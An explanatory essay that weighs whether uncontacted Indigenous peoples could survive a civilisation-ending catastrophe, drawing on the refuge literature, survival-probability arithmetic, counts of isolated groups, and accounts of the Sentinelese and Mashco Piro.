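# Uncontacted and voluntarily isolated peoples as potential survivors of a global catastrophe

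## What is the argument that isolated peoples could outlive a global catastrophe?

The UN Human Rights Council's *Draft Guidelines on the Protection of Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation* (2009) define uncontacted peoples as Indigenous peoples, or parts of them, that keep no regular contact with the majority population and tend to shun all outsiders. These peoples are also called free, hidden or invisible peoples, or peoples in voluntary isolation. Most live in Amazonia. Others live in the dry forest of the Chaco in Paraguay and Bolivia, in Indonesia and West Papua, and on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in its survey *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025).

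The word "uncontacted" can mislead, because these peoples know that others exist. Some occasionally meet neighbouring Indigenous communities, raid villages, or shout warnings from a distance. According to Survival International, most have metal tools that they traded for with other tribes, took from neighbours, or found abandoned or washed ashore. They are not relics of the Stone Age, though officials in Asia and the Pacific have used that label to justify settling them by force. Much of today's isolation began fairly recently. In the western Amazon, rubber barons enslaved and killed thousands of people in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and many of the uncontacted groups there probably descend from those who escaped. OHCHR's *Directrices de protección para los pueblos indígenas en aislamiento* (2012), the final guidelines from the UN's human rights office, accordingly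 widen the definition to include groups that once had contact with the surrounding society and then broke it off.

Sources disagree about whether this isolation is a choice. Survival International describes it as an active and continuing decision, while the UN draft says that for these peoples "isolation is not a voluntary choice but a survival strategy". The two positions are closer than they sound, since people who avoid contact because it killed their relatives are making a choice under threat.

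### Extinction and collapse

These peoples appear in the literature on global catastrophe because researchers distinguish human extinction, the death of every human being, from the collapse of civilisation, which people can survive. Rodriguez, in a study of whether collapse would lead to extinction, defines collapse as the failure of almost all the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications, government) at the same time and for more than six months. In her worst case, a catastrophe kills 99.99% of people, wrecks infrastructure and disrupts the climate. About 800,000 people would still be alive, and Rodriguez thinks it fairly unlikely that humanity would die out as a direct result.

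A few hundred survivors could be enough to prevent human extinction, though they would make no difference to whether civilisation had collapsed. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, roughly the smallest that could be expected to last, at between 100 and 1,000. Eight hundred people are one in ten million of those now alive. Extinction is so hard to bring about largely because so few survivors could be enough. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that every proposed cause would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent.

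How much those few hundred people matter depends on one's moral view. As Beckstead (2015) explains in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, protecting a small remnant looks like poor value per life saved but may look like very good value per future generation that gets to exist. Someone who cares only about people alive today will see little difference between a disaster that spares 500 people and one that spares nobody.

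### Isolated peoples in the writing on refuges

In this literature, a refuge is a place or group especially likely to survive a global catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for building refuges in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). He observed that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, a pattern in which enormous events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. For wars and earthquakes, this means that most of the expected harm comes from extreme events that kill most people on Earth. After such an event, the number of survivors might be close to the minimum humanity needs to continue, so even a small refuge could determine whether humanity survives. A hundred people cannot run an industrial economy and perhaps cannot even sustain a farming one, so Hanson suggested stocking a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and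 subsistence farmers" and the tools they use.

In a passage that Beckstead quotes from *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny wrote that a hundred people might need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but that this would be a small setback compared with extinction. Matheny knew of no self-sufficient, remote, permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity. Apart from the purpose, that description fits the lands of uncontacted peoples fairly well. In *Existential Risks* (2014), Jebari applied the engineering principle of the safety barrier and proposed isolated, self-sufficient shelters with people always in them, so that a failure in one compartment does not spread to the next. The lands of uncontacted peoples also fit this design fairly well, except that Jebari wanted the shelters underground.

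Beckstead's paper cites uncontacted peoples as a reason to doubt that new refuges are needed. Beckstead argues that a new refuge would help only if a catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. This is less likely if other people would survive anyway, so the paper considers who else might. Switzerland has communal bunkers for its whole population, with four and a half months of food. An American nuclear submarine carries more than a hundred people and can stay under water for over 90 days. The paper also lists "largely uncontacted" peoples, of whom Survival International at that time counted more than 100. They are less exposed to diseases that travel through a connected world, and they know how to live without modern technology. Unlike everybody else on the list, they don't rely on a stockpile that could run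 out.

Beckstead concludes that "intuitively" it would be very hard for a global catastrophe to kill all of these peoples at once. He gives no calculation, and he limits the claim to catastrophes in which refuges could help. This excludes "overkill" disasters, such as runaway AI, that would leave no survivors even in a refuge, and "underkill" disasters too small to matter. The isolated peoples are most important to the paper's argument about pandemics. An engineered disease might be far worse than any natural one, but someone would have to make a special effort to get it to people this remote. Beckstead allows that someone might attack them deliberately, or that a disease might spread without human carriers.

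In discussing food crises, Beckstead likens isolated peoples to the pre-human ancestors who lived through great volcanic eruptions. The comparison is useful on diet, since people who hunt, gather and garden do not depend on a grain market. The rest of it comes uncomfortably close to the Stone Age stereotype, and what an ancestral population survived in one place and climate is weak evidence about a particular Amazonian group with steel axes and loggers on its border.

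Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), makes a related argument from how long humans have survived. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk had been even 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. Ord puts the risk of extinction over the next century at around 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics, partly because humans are spread across the world, and at 1 in 30 from engineered ones. A natural pathogen evolves to spread, and kills its hosts only so far as that helps it, whereas a person designing a weapon might be trying to kill everyone. Remoteness is a good defence against a disease that spreads by accident, but a poorer one against an attacker who wants to reach remote people.

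### The premises

Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows.

1. Uncontacted groups are cut off from whatever carries the harm.
2. They need nothing from the industrial world, so its collapse would not starve them.
3. Their fates are separate, so that a disaster which kills one group need not kill the rest.
4. At least one of the groups that survive is large enough to continue.

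If all four claims are true, humanity survives the catastrophe. The claims are of quite different kinds, and evidence for one often doesn't help in assessing another.

Records of sightings, raids, trade and past epidemics help establish whether the groups are cut off. Beckstead relies on the general agreement that many of these peoples lack resistance to diseases common elsewhere, which is good evidence that they have had little contact. This lack of resistance also means that a disease from outside would do exceptional damage if it reached them, and the metal tools show that things from outside do reach them.

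Whether a group is self-sufficient is a question for ethnographers and people who have left the forest, who can say what the group eats, what it makes and what it cannot make. The UN Human Rights Council says these peoples have an intimate knowledge of their surroundings that supports them generation after generation, and infers that keeping their territory is vital to them. They may therefore need no manufactured goods but still depend completely on one stretch of forest. The argument that they could outlive a catastrophe would fail if the catastrophe spared them but ruined that forest.

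The evidence that isolated peoples could survive a disaster that destroys other societies is geographical and ecological. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed almost 230,000 people in 14 countries, and North Sentinel Island, in the Andamans, was among the first places it struck. When an Indian Coast Guard helicopter flew over two days later, its crew saw no sign that the Sentinelese had been harmed, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at them. The crew could not rule out deaths from the air, but the Sentinelese survived as a people without outside help. Rodriguez argues that humanity as a whole has been resilient partly because it consisted of many different groups under different pressures. Many societies have collapsed permanently without causing the others to collapse.

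Whether a group is large enough to found a new population depends on demography and genetics. The groups range from a few people to the roughly 750 uncontacted Mashco Piro of Peru, by Survival International's estimate. By Rodriguez's range of 100 to 1,000 founders, the largest group could plausibly found a population, but the smallest plainly could not unless they joined with others. The groups also have to survive until the catastrophe. Survival International judges that present threats, if unchecked, could destroy almost half of the groups within ten years.

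### The arithmetic of separate fates

The argument is appealing largely because there are many uncontacted groups. Suppose a catastrophe has killed everyone else. Let p be the chance that any one group also dies out, and n the number of groups. If their fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is pⁿ.

If each of 196 groups has a 95% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.95¹⁹⁶, about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. Humanity would almost certainly survive, even though each group would very probably die out. The 95% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each group's chance of dying out is 99%, the chance that all do rises to 14%. If only 30 of the groups are large enough to continue, the chance of losing all 30 is 21% when each faces a 95% risk and 74% when each faces a 99% risk.

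Independence is the assumption that does the work, and it can fail. A common cause is a single event or agent that strikes many groups at once. Let c be the probability of one that kills them all. The chance of extinction is then

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The first term covers the common cause, and the second covers the case where it does not occur and the groups all die separately.

| Groups (n) | Chance each dies (p) | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 10% | c = 50% |
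|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 95% | 0.004% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 196 | 99% | 14% | 15% | 23% | 57% |
| 30 | 95% | 21% | 22% | 29% | 61% |
| 30 | 99% | 74% | 74% | 77% | 87% |

In the top row, c accounts for almost all of the risk that every group dies out. A 1% chance of a common cause raises that risk more than two hundredfold, and no number of additional groups can bring it below 1%. With p at 95%, the chance that all the groups die out separately has already fallen to 1% by the ninetieth group, and the next hundred lower it by less than one percentage point. In the bottom row, there are few viable groups and each has very poor odds, so separate misfortunes are enough to kill them all and the common cause matters less.

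Rodriguez does a similar calculation for the scattered survivors of a collapse. If 800,000 people were left in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45%. If the same people were split into 800 groups of 1,000, it would be about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups of 10,000 and would put the figure at 90% at most, which lowers the chance of extinction to about 1 in 5,000. She warns that the more the groups' fates are correlated, the more this calculation understates the danger. Distance and the loss of transport would make their fates more independent, as would differences between the groups, such as one being mostly farmers and another mostly lawyers. But a nuclear winter would affect every group to some degree, and a large natural disaster could strike all the groups in a region.

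Uncontacted peoples only partly fit Rodriguez's model. They already live apart and have the skills that her survivors would have to learn. But her groups are larger, could live at first on food left over from the collapsed civilisation, and are more varied. Almost all uncontacted peoples live from the forest, and they lack immunity to the same outside diseases.

The groups' fates can also be correlated without a single cause that kills them all. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to be less severe, giving each group a 90% chance of dying out, or more severe, giving each a 99.9% chance. The average is still about 95%, but the chance that all 196 groups die out is now about 41%, nearly ten thousand times the first figure, because greater severity raises the risk for every group at once. This applies whenever the severity of a disaster is uncertain, even if the groups' outcomes would be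 independent once the severity was known.

A single event could kill most of the groups, because 187 of the 196 live in the Amazon. If the forest were destroyed, or a disease spread through all the peoples in it, nine groups would be left, eight in Asia and the Pacific and one in the Chaco. If each of those nine independently had a 95% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 63%.

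## How many uncontacted groups are there, and how many people?

For years the usual estimate was about a hundred groups. UNAM, Mexico's national university, gave that figure for the 2010s, and Beckstead relied on a similar one. Survival estimated "at least 70" in 2000 and at least 196 in its 2025 survey. The number rose because outsiders learned more, and there is no evidence in the survey that new peoples have formed.

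### Why the number rose

Survival International attributes the increase partly to better information. Some governments monitor remote forest more closely than they used to, neighbouring Indigenous communities patrol it and report what they find, and news travels faster. The other cause it gives is that loggers and miners are moving deeper into the forest, which makes it harder for the people living there to stay out of sight.

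Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2024) describes how one isolated group entered the records. A team from the CPT, a Catholic land-rights organisation in Brazil, met some of its members by chance and tried speaking to them in a few of the region's languages. One man stamped on the ground, which the team took as a signal to back away. He seemed interested in their machete, so they disinfected it with alcohol and left it for him. FUNAI, the Brazilian government's Indigenous affairs agency, had no record of the group and added it to its list, so the list grew without any increase in the forest's population.

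Most of the rise in South American records of isolated groups happened before 2019. Instituto Socioambiental's *Com proteção enfraquecida, registros da presença de índios isolados aumentam* (2019) gives 185 records for the continent, up from 84 records fifteen years earlier. *Pueblos Indígenas en Aislamiento y Contacto Inicial y la Extracción de Minerales* (Vaz, 2024), a paper for a UN expert meeting, gives 189, a figure from GTI-PIACI. This network of 21 Indigenous and allied organisations grew out of the 2019 survey, and by 2025 its total was 188. The familiar figure of a hundred groups was therefore out of date well before Survival published its new count.

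The estimate for Asia and the Pacific has fallen. Vaz cites an earlier statement by Survival that at least 40 such peoples lived in Indonesia, West Papua and the Andaman Islands, whereas the 2025 survey counts eight in the whole region. Nothing suggests that more than thirty peoples disappeared in between, so a stricter standard of evidence is the more likely explanation.

### Where the groups live

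| Country or territory | Uncontacted peoples or groups |
|---|---|
| Brazil | 124 |
| Peru | 28 |
| Colombia | 18 |
| Bolivia | 13 |
| Venezuela | 4 |
| Ecuador | 3 |
| Paraguay | 1 |
| Indonesia, apart from West Papua | 4 |
| West Papua | 2 |
| India | 2 |

These figures add up to 199, three more than Survival's total. Some groups cross borders and can appear in two countries' lists, so Survival subtracted the likely duplicates. The Mashco Piro, for example, travel between Peru and Brazil, and the Ayoreo between Bolivia and Paraguay. All three duplicates must be in South America, because Mongabay, an environmental news site, divides the same total into 188 groups there, six in Asia and two in the Pacific. The true overlap could be larger. Vaz puts at least 40 of the South American records in border zones, though a group can live near a border without crossing it.

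Survival speaks of ten countries, which is correct only if West Papua counts separately from Indonesia, which governs it.

Brazil has almost two-thirds of the groups. The densest cluster is in the Yavari-Tapiche region on the Brazil-Peru border, where about 26 peoples and groups live. More than one in eight of the world's uncontacted groups therefore live in one stretch of forest, exposed to the same fires, droughts and traffickers.

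New Guinea is the largest geographic gap in the count. Survival is confident of two peoples or groups in West Papua, the western half of the island, but thinks there could be as many as ten. Indonesian security forces strictly control foreign access, so few outsiders can check. Survival has also received several reports of communities living without lasting outside contact in Papua New Guinea, the independent country in the eastern half. It has not confirmed these reports and leaves the communities out of the 196.

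Other groups may live in Suriname, French Guiana, Malaysia and Thailand. If Survival added all the unconfirmed cases, its total would reach as many as 225. Some anthropologists have suggested that very isolated hunter-gatherers may also live in the forests of Central Africa, but Survival has too little evidence to judge.

### What counts as one group

To add a group to the list of widely known ones, Survival required either direct accounts from at least two sources, which it then tested, or evidence verified by the relevant government. Its researchers interviewed neighbours, anthropologists and people with uncontacted relatives, and used data from specialist organisations in Brazil and Colombia. Groups that occasionally meet outsiders still count as uncontacted, including some Awá-Guajá people who approached a Guajajara village in the Brazilian state of Maranhão in November 2026, accepted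 food and went back into the forest.

Much of the evidence is what people leave behind, such as footprints, shelters, gardens and traps. Antenor Vaz, who helped develop Brazil's methods in the late 1980s and now advises GTI-PIACI, described the work in a Mongabay interview, *Methods to recognize the Amazon's isolated peoples* (2025). Field teams follow up reports from other people, study satellite images, and enter an area only when they are certain that the isolated group is elsewhere. Some teams stop once they have checked the original report, while others keep looking for new traces because a state must know how far a territory extends to protect it. The design of an arrow or the cut on a branch can help identify the people who left it.

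Such traces can show that people live in a place, but not whether two sets of traces come from the same people. Brazil handles this by counting each group separately. It lists eight uncontacted groups of Yanomami, who probably speak the same language or similar dialects but live far apart and may never meet. Survival also counts groups separately in Brazil, but everywhere else it counts whole peoples. Venezuela may have up to five uncontacted Yanomami groups, which Survival's total counts as one people. The two or three Shompen groups on India's Great Nicobar Island also count as one people, as do the various Mashco Piro groups, whose territory is nearly half the size of Costa Rica.

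The total of 196 therefore mixes single groups with whole peoples. Survival says that counting every group separately would certainly raise it. Counting only whole peoples would presumably lower it, since merging Brazil's eight Yanomami groups would alone remove seven entries. Neither unit is obviously better for assessing who might survive a catastrophe. If two groups of the same people never meet, one could escape an epidemic that reached the other, but both would probably eat the same foods and depend on the same kind of forest.

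### Official registers

Governments have confirmed far fewer groups than Survival lists. FUNAI now has 115 records, of which the Brazilian state has confirmed 29 and the other 86 are still under study (Oliveira 2026, *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados*). Confirmation is slow. Coiab and Opi, two organisations that work for isolated peoples, told Brasil de Fato that FUNAI's teams had confirmed only five of more than 80 records under investigation since 2010. A long wait may be due more to staffing and politics than to an absence of people. But some of the unconfirmed records could be duplicates, or traces of people who have since moved or died, and nobody has published an estimate of how many.

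Bond (2025) reports another count for Brazil, 119 peoples, from a book on isolated peoples in the Amazon and the Chaco. The Indigenous Missionary Council (CIMI), a Catholic organisation, compiled it. The Brazilian totals of 115, 119 and 124 are close to one another, but counting only confirmed records lowers the figure to 29.

*¿Quiénes son los PIACI y por qué debemos defenderlos?* (2026), an infographic from Peru's national Indigenous organisation, AIDESEP, cites the culture ministry's figure of 25 peoples with more than 7,500 members. This figure includes both isolated peoples and recently contacted ones, who have begun lasting relations with the rest of Peruvian society. Survival's figure of 28 covers only uncontacted peoples, so the two estimates of uncontacted peoples differ by more than three. AIDESEP thinks the population could be much larger than the ministry's figure.

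The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, part of the Organization of American States, has published estimates but not a continuously updated register. Together with Survival's earlier figures, these estimates give a range of 100 to 200 uncontacted peoples.

| Who counted | Area | What the count covers | Total | Confirmed or recognised by the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival International, 2025 | World | Groups in Brazil, peoples elsewhere | 196 | no single figure |
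| GTI-PIACI, 2025 | South America | Records of isolated peoples | 188 | 60 |
| FUNAI, 2026 | Brazil | Records of isolated groups | 115 | 29 |
| CIMI, 2025 | Brazil | Isolated peoples | 119 | no figure |
| Peru's culture ministry, cited in 2026 | Peru | Isolated and recently contacted peoples | 25 | 25 |

Oliveira reports 119 confirmed records in the Amazon and the Chaco, citing an anthropologist who was describing a regional survey. This figure is probably a mistake. Instituto Socioambiental's *Países da Pan-Amazônia discutem rede de proteção aos povos indígenas isolados*, which summarises the 2019 survey, gives 66 confirmed records and 119 awaiting confirmation. Oliveira's article seems to have described the unconfirmed records as confirmed.

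### Disputes over the count

Survival is a campaign group, and a high count helps its case for protecting land. Grattan (2025), in *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*, an Associated Press report, calls Survival's survey one of the broadest tallies yet attempted. Survival's South American total matches GTI-PIACI's exactly, which is somewhat reassuring, but the two counts are not independent because both organisations draw on the same Brazilian and Colombian specialists. GTI-PIACI does not simply repeat Survival's claims, however. Its secretary told Mongabay that he lacked the information to endorse Survival's ten-year forecast of losses.

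People who deny that particular groups exist often have an interest in denying it. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García, said that environmentalists opposed to oil drilling had invented the "unconnected" Amazon native. Survival reports that Brazilian officials under President Jair Bolsonaro conspired to suppress evidence of uncontacted people in one territory so that ranchers could use the land. In 2023 the French mining company Eramet, which operates on the land of the Hongana Manyawa in Indonesia, said that such populations "do not really exist" even in places as vast as Amazonia.

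Vaz explains that once a state accepts that a people exists, it has to mark out that people's territory. Ranchers, miners and oil companies often want the same land, which creates an incentive to deny that the people exists. Vaz says that few legislators in South America now deny outright that isolated peoples exist, because the evidence has become too strong. Instead, some in Peru, Brazil and Paraguay call the methods used to confirm this unscientific, and use that claim in court or when rewriting laws.

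Official recognition does not always lead to protection. Peru recognized in 2018 that isolated peoples live in the Yavarí Mirim area, but in September 2025 a government commission rejected the study needed to create a reserve there, according to AIDESEP (2026).

The strongest reason to doubt the exact figure is that so many records are still unconfirmed. If only the 60 groups that South American states recognise were real, the chance of losing them all would be 4.6% instead of 0.004%, assuming, as in the earlier illustration, that each group independently faces a 95% risk.

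### From groups to people

Nobody has counted the people in these groups. Oliveira notes that it is hard to say how many there are because FUNAI avoids contact. Estimates are based on sightings, accounts from neighbours and relatives, and houses and gardens visible from above.

The Mashco Piro, who number about 750 and live in several separate groups, are the most numerous uncontacted people known. In 1998 the International Work Group for Indigenous Affairs estimated that there were between 100 and 250 of them. To grow from 250 to 750 by 2025, they would have had to increase by about 4% a year, close to the fastest growth recorded in any human population, so much of the difference must come from better information.

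About 500 Hongana Manyawa live uncontacted on the Indonesian island of Halmahera. Other Hongana Manyawa have contact with outsiders, and some of them remember relatives who stayed in the forest. Their memories give researchers a source of information that is missing for most Amazonian groups.

The Sentinelese are the best-known uncontacted people and among the hardest to count. India's census recorded 39 of them in 2001 and 15 in 2011. Both times, officials counted only the people they could see from a distance, and North Sentinel Island is thickly forested and about the size of Manhattan. The counts are therefore minimums, and the drop between them is not evidence that the population shrank. Most other estimates range from 50 to 200, and a few go as high as 500, but these depend on guesses about how many people stay out of sight.

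The smallest groups have only a handful of people. The Akuntsu in Brazil numbered seven when outsiders contacted them in 1995, after gunmen hired by ranchers had massacred the rest. Three are alive today.

The 196 uncontacted groups would total 9,800 people if they averaged 50 each, and 19,600 if they averaged 100. The Inter-American Commission and Survival estimate a total of up to 10,000, which fits an average of about 50. Some accounts give a total in the tens of thousands, which would require an average above 100. That is hard to reconcile with the list of groups, where the largest known population is 750 and some groups have only a few members.

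Peru's official total of 7,500 people in 25 peoples includes both isolated and recently contacted people, and the ministry does not count them separately. The overall average is 300 members per people, but the average for uncontacted peoples alone cannot be calculated from that total.

No one has published a count of groups with more than 100 members, but a rough estimate is about 24 of the 196 groups. This assumes that half the groups have fewer than 25 people, that the average is 51, and that sizes follow a lognormal distribution, a common pattern in which most values are small and a few are very large. Under these assumptions, the total population is about 10,000, and the largest group would probably have about 600 people, not far from the Mashco Piro's 750.

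Doubling every group's size gives a total close to 20,000 people, with about 55 groups of more than 100. The largest group would then probably have about 1,200 people, well above any known figure, so the smaller total fits the evidence better. Both results depend on an assumed pattern of group sizes, and "two dozen" is only a plausible order of magnitude.

The bottom of Rodriguez's range for a minimum viable population is 100 people. If only groups larger than that could continue on their own, the number of groups that matters for human survival would be closer to 24 than 196. If each of the 24 had a 95% risk of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing them all would be 29%. Some of the 24 would be peoples like the Mashco Piro, who live in several groups, so even fewer single communities would pass the threshold. Smaller groups could still contribute if they could find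 and marry into one another.

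## How far can they live without goods from outside?

Survival International calls uncontacted peoples the most self-sufficient on the planet, though most use metal tools they cannot make and some take food from their neighbours' gardens. Whether they could outlast the industrial world depends partly on how badly they need these tools and this food.

### Living from the forest

Outsiders know about daily life in these groups mainly from contacted relatives and people who have left the forest. When Rita Piripkura was born in Brazil, probably in the 1970s, all of her people were uncontacted. They hunted, fished, gathered fruit and honey, and slept in shelters made of palm leaves. After loggers killed nine of them, her family made a canoe from a jatobá tree and fled in the dark.

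The Yanomami of Brazil and Venezuela, most of whom have contact with outsiders, use about 500 plant species for food, medicine, tools and building. They eat more than 40 kinds of wild honey and 50 kinds of fish. They grind the leaves of certain vines, pour the pulp into a stream to stun the fish, and scoop them up in baskets when they float to the surface. These figures describe a population of 45,000, and a small uncontacted group may know only some of these species and techniques.

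Medicine also comes from the forest. Yanomami researchers in one village catalogued 101 plants, six fungi and 14 insects that people there use as remedies, but the catalogue does not show how well the remedies work. Survival International gives 72 as the most common age of death among modern hunter-gatherers. This suggests that adults can live long lives without hospitals, though many people could still die in childhood.

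### Gardens

Many Amazonian groups also grow crops. In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used satellite images to follow the gardens of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. Slash-and-burn gardeners fell a patch of forest, let the wood dry, burn it and plant in the cleared ground. Satellites recorded 44 fires around the clearings of the largest group, all between the end of July and mid-October, late in the dry season. That group of about 400 people cleared an average of 11.6 hectares a year, or roughly 290 square metres per person. Aerial photographs of one group on the Peru-Brazil border show manioc, papaya and bananas growing around its communal houses.

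A garden keeps people near one place until the harvest and is visible from the air. Some groups under attack have stopped planting for these reasons. Walker and colleagues think outside pressure probably pushed the Mashco Piro to give up gardening, and arguably several other South American peoples, including the Aché, the Sirionó and the Guajá. Survival International, which calls the Guajá the Awá, similarly reports that they seem to have given up crops so they could keep moving away from loggers. For these peoples, a life of hunting and gathering may be fairly recent.

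Other groups both hunt and plant. Gilberto Mainguejai Etacore, an Ayoreo man from Paraguay, was three when his family left the forest in 2004. He thinks his uncontacted relatives hunt over long distances and sometimes plant seeds, and that they return to the middle of their territory, where they cannot hear the bulldozers.

Sources disagree about whether gardening or nomadic hunting and gathering is more common. Walker and colleagues write that most isolated Amazonian peoples live in semi-settled villages and keep gardens, while Survival International describes the vast majority of uncontacted peoples as nomads who live mostly by hunting and gathering. Neither gives a count. Satellite studies will overrepresent gardeners because they miss groups that clear no forest.

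### The Sentinelese

The Sentinelese have less access to outside goods than almost anyone. They live alone on North Sentinel Island, inside a ring of coral. *The Last Island of the Savages* (Goodheart, 2000) explains that their dugout canoes are not seaworthy, so they use them only in the calm lagoon. They have no neighbours within reach to trade with or raid.

The Sentinelese eat wild pigs, turtles, fish, shellfish, lizards, honey, fruit and roots, and nobody has seen them farm. In 1967 the anthropologist T. N. Pandit landed with an Indian government party and followed footprints to a camp of 18 small leaf-roofed huts. The people had gone into the forest, but their fires were still burning. They had left behind honey, pig bones, wild fruit, fishing nets, cane baskets, bamboo pots, wooden buckets, and bows and arrows.

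Fire may be a weak point. According to Goodheart, the Andamanese never learned to make fire, but took it from lightning strikes and kept embers alive in hollow trees. This claim comes from British colonial observers of other Andaman peoples, and nobody has watched the Sentinelese long enough to know whether they can light a fire. If they cannot, they depend on keeping at least one fire on the island burning.

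The Sentinelese get their iron mostly from the sea. In 1867 the captain of the *Nineveh*, a merchant ship that had struck the reef, reported that the islanders' arrows seemed to have iron tips. There is no sign that they smelt ore. They hammer scraps into shape with stones and sharpen them on whetstones. The freighter *Primrose* ran aground off North Sentinel Island in 1981, and the islanders took iron from the wreck. M. A. Mohammad, a scrap dealer who later dismantled the ship, recalled that men came out by canoe two or three times a month for about 18 months and accepted bananas and small pieces of metal. Government parties also left iron on the beach in the 1980s, in pieces about the right size for arrowheads.

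Apart from those friendly exchanges, the Sentinelese have mostly refused contact. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, seized an elderly couple and four children and took them to Port Blair, where the couple fell ill and died. Portman sent the children back with presents. In 1974 a film crew left a pig, a doll, coconuts and cookware on the beach, and an islander shot the director in the thigh. The islanders speared and buried the pig and the doll but kept the coconuts and cookware. For a time in 1991 they came unarmed to meet official parties. *Meet the first woman to contact one of the world's most isolated tribes* (Zakeer, 2018) describes how the anthropologist Madhumala Chattopadhyay floated coconuts to them. The islanders shot arrows at later parties, and India ended its regular contact missions in the 1990s. They killed two fishermen who drifted ashore in 2006 and an American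 missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018.

Officials left their last gifts in 2005. Nine years later, an official party sailed round the island and saw men carrying axes and daggers, so the islanders had kept their metal tools without help from the state.

The tsunami of December 2004 was a much harder test. The helicopter crew saw no sign of harm two days afterwards, but the earthquake had raised the sea floor by about 1.5 metres, which left the reefs above water and destroyed the shallow lagoons where the Sentinelese fished. Later expeditions counted 32 people in three places and found no bodies. The 2014 party saw muscular adults, small children, and young men gathering coconuts by canoe. Many islanders would probably have starved if they had relied on the lagoons alone, so they must have found enough food in the forest or on other parts of the coast.

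Survival International's *The most isolated tribe in the world?* claims that, of the tens of millions of people affected by the 2004 tsunami, only the Sentinelese needed no help. But nobody landed to find out how they were coping. We also don't know for certain how they escaped the waves. Anvita Abbi, a linguist who studies Andamanese languages, argues that the islands' peoples recognised the danger from the movement of the sea and ran to safety. Her evidence, such as the six terms for distance from the shore in Great Andamanese, comes from neighbouring peoples because no outsider understands Sentinelese.

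Paul, Justin and Chatterjee note in *Sentinelese contacts* (2024) that the islanders' language, customary laws and traditional knowledge are still unknown. Most visitors have watched from boats or aircraft, and those who reached the camps usually found them empty. Goodheart writes that heavy surf closes the gaps in the reef from April or May through November, so planned visits have mostly taken place in the calm months. Outsiders can only guess what the Sentinelese live on during the monsoon, which may be the hardest part of the year.

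### The Mashco Piro

The Mashco Piro of Peru call themselves Nomole ("relatives"). In the 1890s the private army of rubber baron Carlos Fitzcarrald killed most of those living in one river valley, and the survivors retreated into remote forest. The Mashco Piro now spend the dry months on riverbanks, where they build palm-leaf huts, fish and collect turtle eggs, and they return to the forest when the rains come.

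Most encounters happen on the rivers. In 2013 a group of Mashco Piro appeared across the water from a village of the neighbouring Yine, who speak a related language, and asked for bananas, rope and machetes. Enriquez Añez, a Yine man, told Survival International in 2024 that the Mashco Piro sometimes come for manioc and bananas and want nothing else. He supposed these were scarce in their territory. Some Yine villages plant an extra garden for them near the edge of the forest. Other meetings have been violent, and in 2024 a group of Mashco Piro killed at least two loggers.

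The Mashco Piro may take bananas because they are hungry, or because they like a crop they no longer grow. Añez describes them as tall, strong and fast, which doesn't suggest chronic hunger. They have apparently lived for generations mainly on wild food, so their neighbours' crops are probably a supplement. If a catastrophe killed the Yine, the Mashco Piro would lose that supplement, though they could harvest the abandoned gardens for a while and replant from them. Manioc grows from stem cuttings and bananas from shoots, so a people that has given up both needs somebody else's garden to start growing them again.

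### If the metal wore out

Metal would remain available for some time after the factories closed. Any catastrophe that killed the people of the surrounding region but spared the forest would leave behind boats, sawmills and logging camps with far more steel than a few thousand people could use. The Sentinelese have made weapons from wreckage without a forge. Thin blades rust quickly in a wet forest, but heavy machinery would last much longer. Groups far from any road or river port would have the most trouble reaching this metal.

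If the metal eventually ran out, hunters and fishers would have substitutes, some of which they already use. The Sentinelese tip their fishing arrows and spears with areca palm as well as iron. Mashco Piro arrows have bamboo tips. In Brazil's Massaco territory, uncontacted people sharpen hardwood stakes with the tooth of an agouti, a large rodent.

Living without outside goods would be harder for gardeners, because they have to fell trees. A stone axe takes several times as long as a steel one to cut down a tree, and longer still if the wood is hard. At the rate that Walker and colleagues measured in the largest group, a family of five clears about 1,450 square metres a year. As an illustration, if that took ten days with steel and stone were five times slower, it would take fifty days with stone. The family could reduce the work by using each plot for longer, clearing young regrowth instead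 of old forest, or eating more wild food.

History shows that people can live without goods from outside. Before Europeans arrived, Indigenous people in Amazonia planted and managed much of the rainforest without iron tools. People have lived in the Australian outback for some 50,000 years, nearly all of that time without metal. *Archaic and Living Traditions* (Prakash, 2024) reports that heaps of discarded shells show people were living in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands about 2,370 years ago. Shipwrecks can hardly have supplied them with iron throughout that time.

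But those people had learned to make stone tools from their parents. A group that has used steel for several generations may have nobody who can make a good stone axe, and suitable stone is scarce in much of the lowland Amazon. Walker and colleagues point out that small populations on the fringes are more likely to lose complex technology. A gardening people might go through some hungry years while it relearned the craft or switched to wild food. The Mashco Piro and the Awá, who have already given up their gardens, would have less to relearn.

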